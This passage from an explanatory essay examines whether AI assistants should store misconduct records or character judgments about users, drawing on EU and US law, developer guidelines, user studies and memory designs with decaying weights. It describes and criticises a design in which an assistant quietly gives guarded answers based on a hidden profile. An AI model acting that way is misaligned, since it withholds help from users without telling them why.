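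Companies could once get around this easily by having one firm compute a score and another act on it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes one such case, in which a lender refused a loan to a German woman, "OQ", after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

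The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap by ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if the firms that receive it give it a determining role, according to the court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has complained, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*.

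For AI providers, the ruling matters most where a score leads to a ban. Suppose a model marks Robin's account "high-risk" and a moderator with two minutes per case confirms nearly every such mark. The mark played the determining role, much as SCHUFA's score did, even though the provider could say that a person decided. The same is true if the provider passes the mark to another company, whose software then blocks Robin.

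A slightly vaguer answer about a router is unlikely to affect anyone as much as a refused loan. Losing an account might, at least for someone like Ines, who needs it for her job. Article 22 would then allow the decision only under one of its exceptions and with a real chance to object. But Article 22 gives Robin little protection against an assistant that gives slightly guarded answers for years, because no single answer has a significant enough effect.

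On the same day, the court ruled on how long credit agencies may keep insolvency records. When a German court releases someone from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register shows the release for six months. The agencies' code of conduct let them keep that information for three years. The court held that they must delete it when the register does, because the release is meant to let people take part in economic life again. No public register exists for refused prompts, so an AI provider has to justify its own retention period, and keeping a record of a single question indefinitely would be difficult to justify.

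The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including one to Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change to Article 22.

### The American rule on reports about character

American federal law has regulated judgments of character since 1970, but only when companies trade in them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that bear on, among other things, a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" and are used to decide on credit, insurance, a job or similar matters. Anyone who decides against a person because of such a report must tell them, and the person can dispute the report with the agency that compiled it. The agency then usually has 30 days to investigate. Agencies must also leave most negative information out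 of their reports after seven years.

The Act excludes a company's reports of its own dealings with a customer, so it would not apply if a provider wrote "dishonest" in Robin's file and used the label only to run its own assistant. It very likely would apply if the provider sold such labels to landlords. Unlike this American law, European law limits the note itself, even if the provider never sells it.

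### What developers tell their models to assume

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents about how each company wants its models to behave. Both favour giving users the benefit of the doubt.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to avoid assuming bad intent unless the evidence is clear. A model should tell a user where to buy a knife for a friend's birthday, but not where to buy one to kill the friend.

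Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence as one way a model can be too cautious. Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because they are so dangerous, but it can help with others even if most senders mean badly, because little harm could follow.

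Neither document, in these versions, sets a rule for when a model may carry a moral judgment of a user into later conversations. But the constitution's method suggests that a stored entry should help narrow down who might be sending a message. Without any record, the people who might send Robin's June message are all those who ask about devices on a home network, and almost all of them are harmless. With the March record, they are the people who ask this after asking how to spy on an ex, a smaller and more worrying group that the model can still reason about. A record that Robin is dishonest would hardly narrow the group, because nearly everyone lies sometimes, and it would not indicate what Robin might want with a router.

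### How users react to inferences about them

Monteiro and colleagues tested how people feel about seeing what a model can infer about them. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the US, who loaded their own chat histories into a tool built for the study. The tool drew inferences in six categories, such as relationships, goals and psychological traits. In each category, participants picked the inference they found most striking, and the tool added the one it had scored as most sensitive from the rest. This produced 215 inferences, 12 per participant except for one who had 11, which participants rated on scales from 1 to 5.

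People were mostly curious. Their average comfort was 4.0, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising bothered them most. These 23 inferences averaged 1.74 for comfort, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences because the inferences were wrong, and with 15 others even though they rated them as accurate. They saw no good reason for the system to know 23 of the 166 accurate ones.

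Some of the wrong inferences came from problems that would also affect a record of misconduct. The tool attributed a detail to one participant that came from a job advert they had pasted in. It also drew on chats by another person who shared the account. One woman objected that it had treated a single request as a habit and wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time", an objection Robin could also make.

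Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate but private ones, and have task-specific ones expire. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve conversations (3.75), but much less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act on a user's behalf (2.34) using them.

The sample was small, at 18 people, and most were keen AI users. The study covered uses that were meant to be helpful or commercial, but not inferences that made the assistant suspicious of the user, so an average comfort of 4.0 shouldn't reassure a provider that wants to store character judgments. The finding about surprise is more useful, because a secret file on someone's honesty would be intrusive and would surprise them when they found out about it.

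### Whether memory controls work

ChatGPT and Claude already let people read and delete what memory has saved. The evidence on how well this protects them isn't encouraging.

Dash and colleagues compared ChatGPT's saved memories with OpenAI's stated policy of not saving sensitive details unless the user asks. About 7% of the entries contained information in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health. Of the 65 people with saved memories, 35 had at least one such entry. More than half of all entries described something psychological, usually what the person wanted. These figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the entries, and it matched human annotators only 73% of the time on what counted as personal or specially protected data. But they suggest that a rule such as "never store moral judgments" would need regular checks of what the software actually saves.

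Most of the memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said, so the list is worth reading. But a control that depends on people checking the list will still miss many errors, because people leave many of an assistant's wrong assumptions uncorrected even when they see them in the chat.

A deleted inference could also come back if a background process analyzes the same chats again. To prevent this, the provider would have to store the user's correction as well, for example "user says the March question was about the tone of the texts".

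Dash and colleagues also tried prevention, training models to reword a question before the user sends it so that it reveals less about the user. For more than 94% of the reworded questions, the models could no longer attribute the sensitive information to the user. This suits a question about a rash, but it would suit Robin's March question less well, because the personal details distinguish a jealous ex from a woman checking her sister's phone.

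### Four designs for Robin's second request

Suppose that when Robin asks about the network scan in June, the March entry may be false, because the software misread the question or a housemate typed it. Four ways of handling memory lead to quite different results:

| Design | What happens in June | What a false record costs Robin | How Robin learns of it | How Robin can correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
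| No record across chats | The assistant explains how to do the scan | Nothing | There is nothing to learn | There is nothing to correct |
| Dated event records that expire | The assistant mentions the March request and asks whether the scan has to do with the former partner | An awkward question, for a few months, when the subject is other people's devices | From the assistant, or from a list in the settings | By comparing the entry with the log or adding a statement |
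| A risk estimate for one kind of harm, with human review | Nothing changes unless the estimate passes a threshold, in which case a reviewer reads the relevant chats before restricting anything | A stranger may read private messages, and Robin may lose help with one subject | From a notice, if the provider sends one | By correcting the events behind the estimate and having it recalculated |
| A general character profile | The assistant gives a guarded answer and may not say why | Some distrust in every conversation | Perhaps never | By somehow proving to be honest |

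Keeping no record is the best design for Robin if the entry is false, but the worst for the former partner if it is true. It still allows some protection. The assistant can refuse requests that are dangerous no matter who makes them, and it can ask everyone who wants to scan a network who owns it, but it can't notice that this request is Robin's second step.

Event records let the assistant catch the second step with few drawbacks. Much of the benefit comes from the assistant mentioning the record openly, because Robin can then correct a mistake immediately. A guilty user can lie but will know that the assistant remembers, which may deter some people.

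Deciding how much control to give users is difficult. If Robin can delete the entry, a stalker can delete a similar one just before asking another question. A provider could reasonably let users see and dispute safety records but not delete them before they expire. OpenAI's safety summaries already continue when a user switches memory off. Limiting users' control in this way is defensible for a short list of serious harms, but much harder to defend if the list grows to cover rudeness or odd questions.

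A risk estimate makes more sense when many weak signs add up, as in payment fraud, than for a single request like Robin's. The provider can test the estimate and publish how often it is right, but Robin has to trust that the testing and the human review actually happen. Having a person read private chats is also a serious intrusion, so a provider should do it only for harms that justify it.

The character profile does worst, even by its own standard. It adds a warning in cases such as the letter to the landlord, but these are also the cases where the EU's ban on social scoring is most likely to apply and where the evidence that the warning would be right is weakest. A false profile is also the hardest to discover, because if the assistant seems a bit cool, Robin will probably attribute it to the latest update.

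### How a record can lose weight

An expiry date is easy to understand, but it treats a record as fully relevant one day and irrelevant the next. A half-life is more gradual. If a record has a half-life of *h* days, then after *t* days its weight is

w = (1/2)^(t/h).

The record keeps half its original weight after one half-life, a quarter after two, and an eighth after three.

The weight has to feed into a decision somehow. In an earlier example with invented numbers, asking how to spy on an ex multiplied the odds that a later network scan was sinister by about 55, from roughly 0.2% to 10%. Suppose that this is the effect of a brand-new record and that the half-life is 90 days. The provider can then multiply the odds by 55^w instead of 55:

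| Date | Weight of the March record | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the scan is sinister |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 March | 1 | 55 | 10% |
| 10 June | 1/2 | 7.4 | 1.5% |
| 8 September | 1/4 | 2.7 | 0.5% |
| 7 December | 1/8 | 1.7 | 0.3% |
| No record | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

By December, Robin is almost indistinguishable from anyone else who asks. The weight never reaches zero, so the provider should also delete the record eventually. After three half-lives, the provider loses very little by deleting it.

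If a user makes several such requests, the provider can add up their weights. With records deleted after 270 days, someone who asks every 90 days how to spy on people would have a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 after the third request and each later one. That total stays high for as long as the requests continue, while the weight of Robin's single request keeps shrinking. The provider would need a separate method to turn a total above 1 into odds, because repeated requests from one person aren't independent evidence.

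Ines's case shows the limits of this approach. If her work on the hospital's servers causes one false flag a week, her total will settle at about 17 and stay there as long as she keeps her job. Only a credential or a better monitor would help her.

The 90-day figure is invented, but a provider could measure the right one. It could check how often people with a record make another such request after three, six and twelve months, compare that rate with everyone else's, and choose the half-life that fits. Different harms would probably need different half-lives, since a short one would miss someone who stalks a new partner every few years.

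A character profile can't fade properly with age, because a judgment like "dishonest" has no date to measure its age from. Software could use the date it last updated the profile, but if it rewrites the profile every week, the judgment will never appear more than a week old.

### Ending a conversation without keeping a grudge

Some bad behaviour doesn't need to be recorded. Suppose Robin swears at the assistant for half an hour after the refusal in March. The provider may want to stop the abuse, but it hardly needs a record of it in June.

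In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a conversation as a last resort, after persistent abuse or repeated requests for extremely harmful content. Anthropic told the models not to do this when someone might be in danger. The user can't continue that chat, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message. Ending one conversation doesn't change how the model treats the user in the next.

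Counting how often a system ends conversations with a user, as OpenAI plans to do with users who fixate on violence, is reasonable when other people could get hurt. Keeping a record of insults to a program protects no one, because the insults don't put anyone else at risk.

Both kinds of behaviour can occur in the same chat, as they do in Robin's. The provider can keep a dated record of the request to read the former partner's messages and discard the swearing. It has good reason to do so, because models like those Holmov and colleagues tested barely distinguish a hostile manner from malicious intent. If the record said "asked how to read a former partner's messages, became abusive", a model reading it in June might react more strongly to "became abusive" than to the request.
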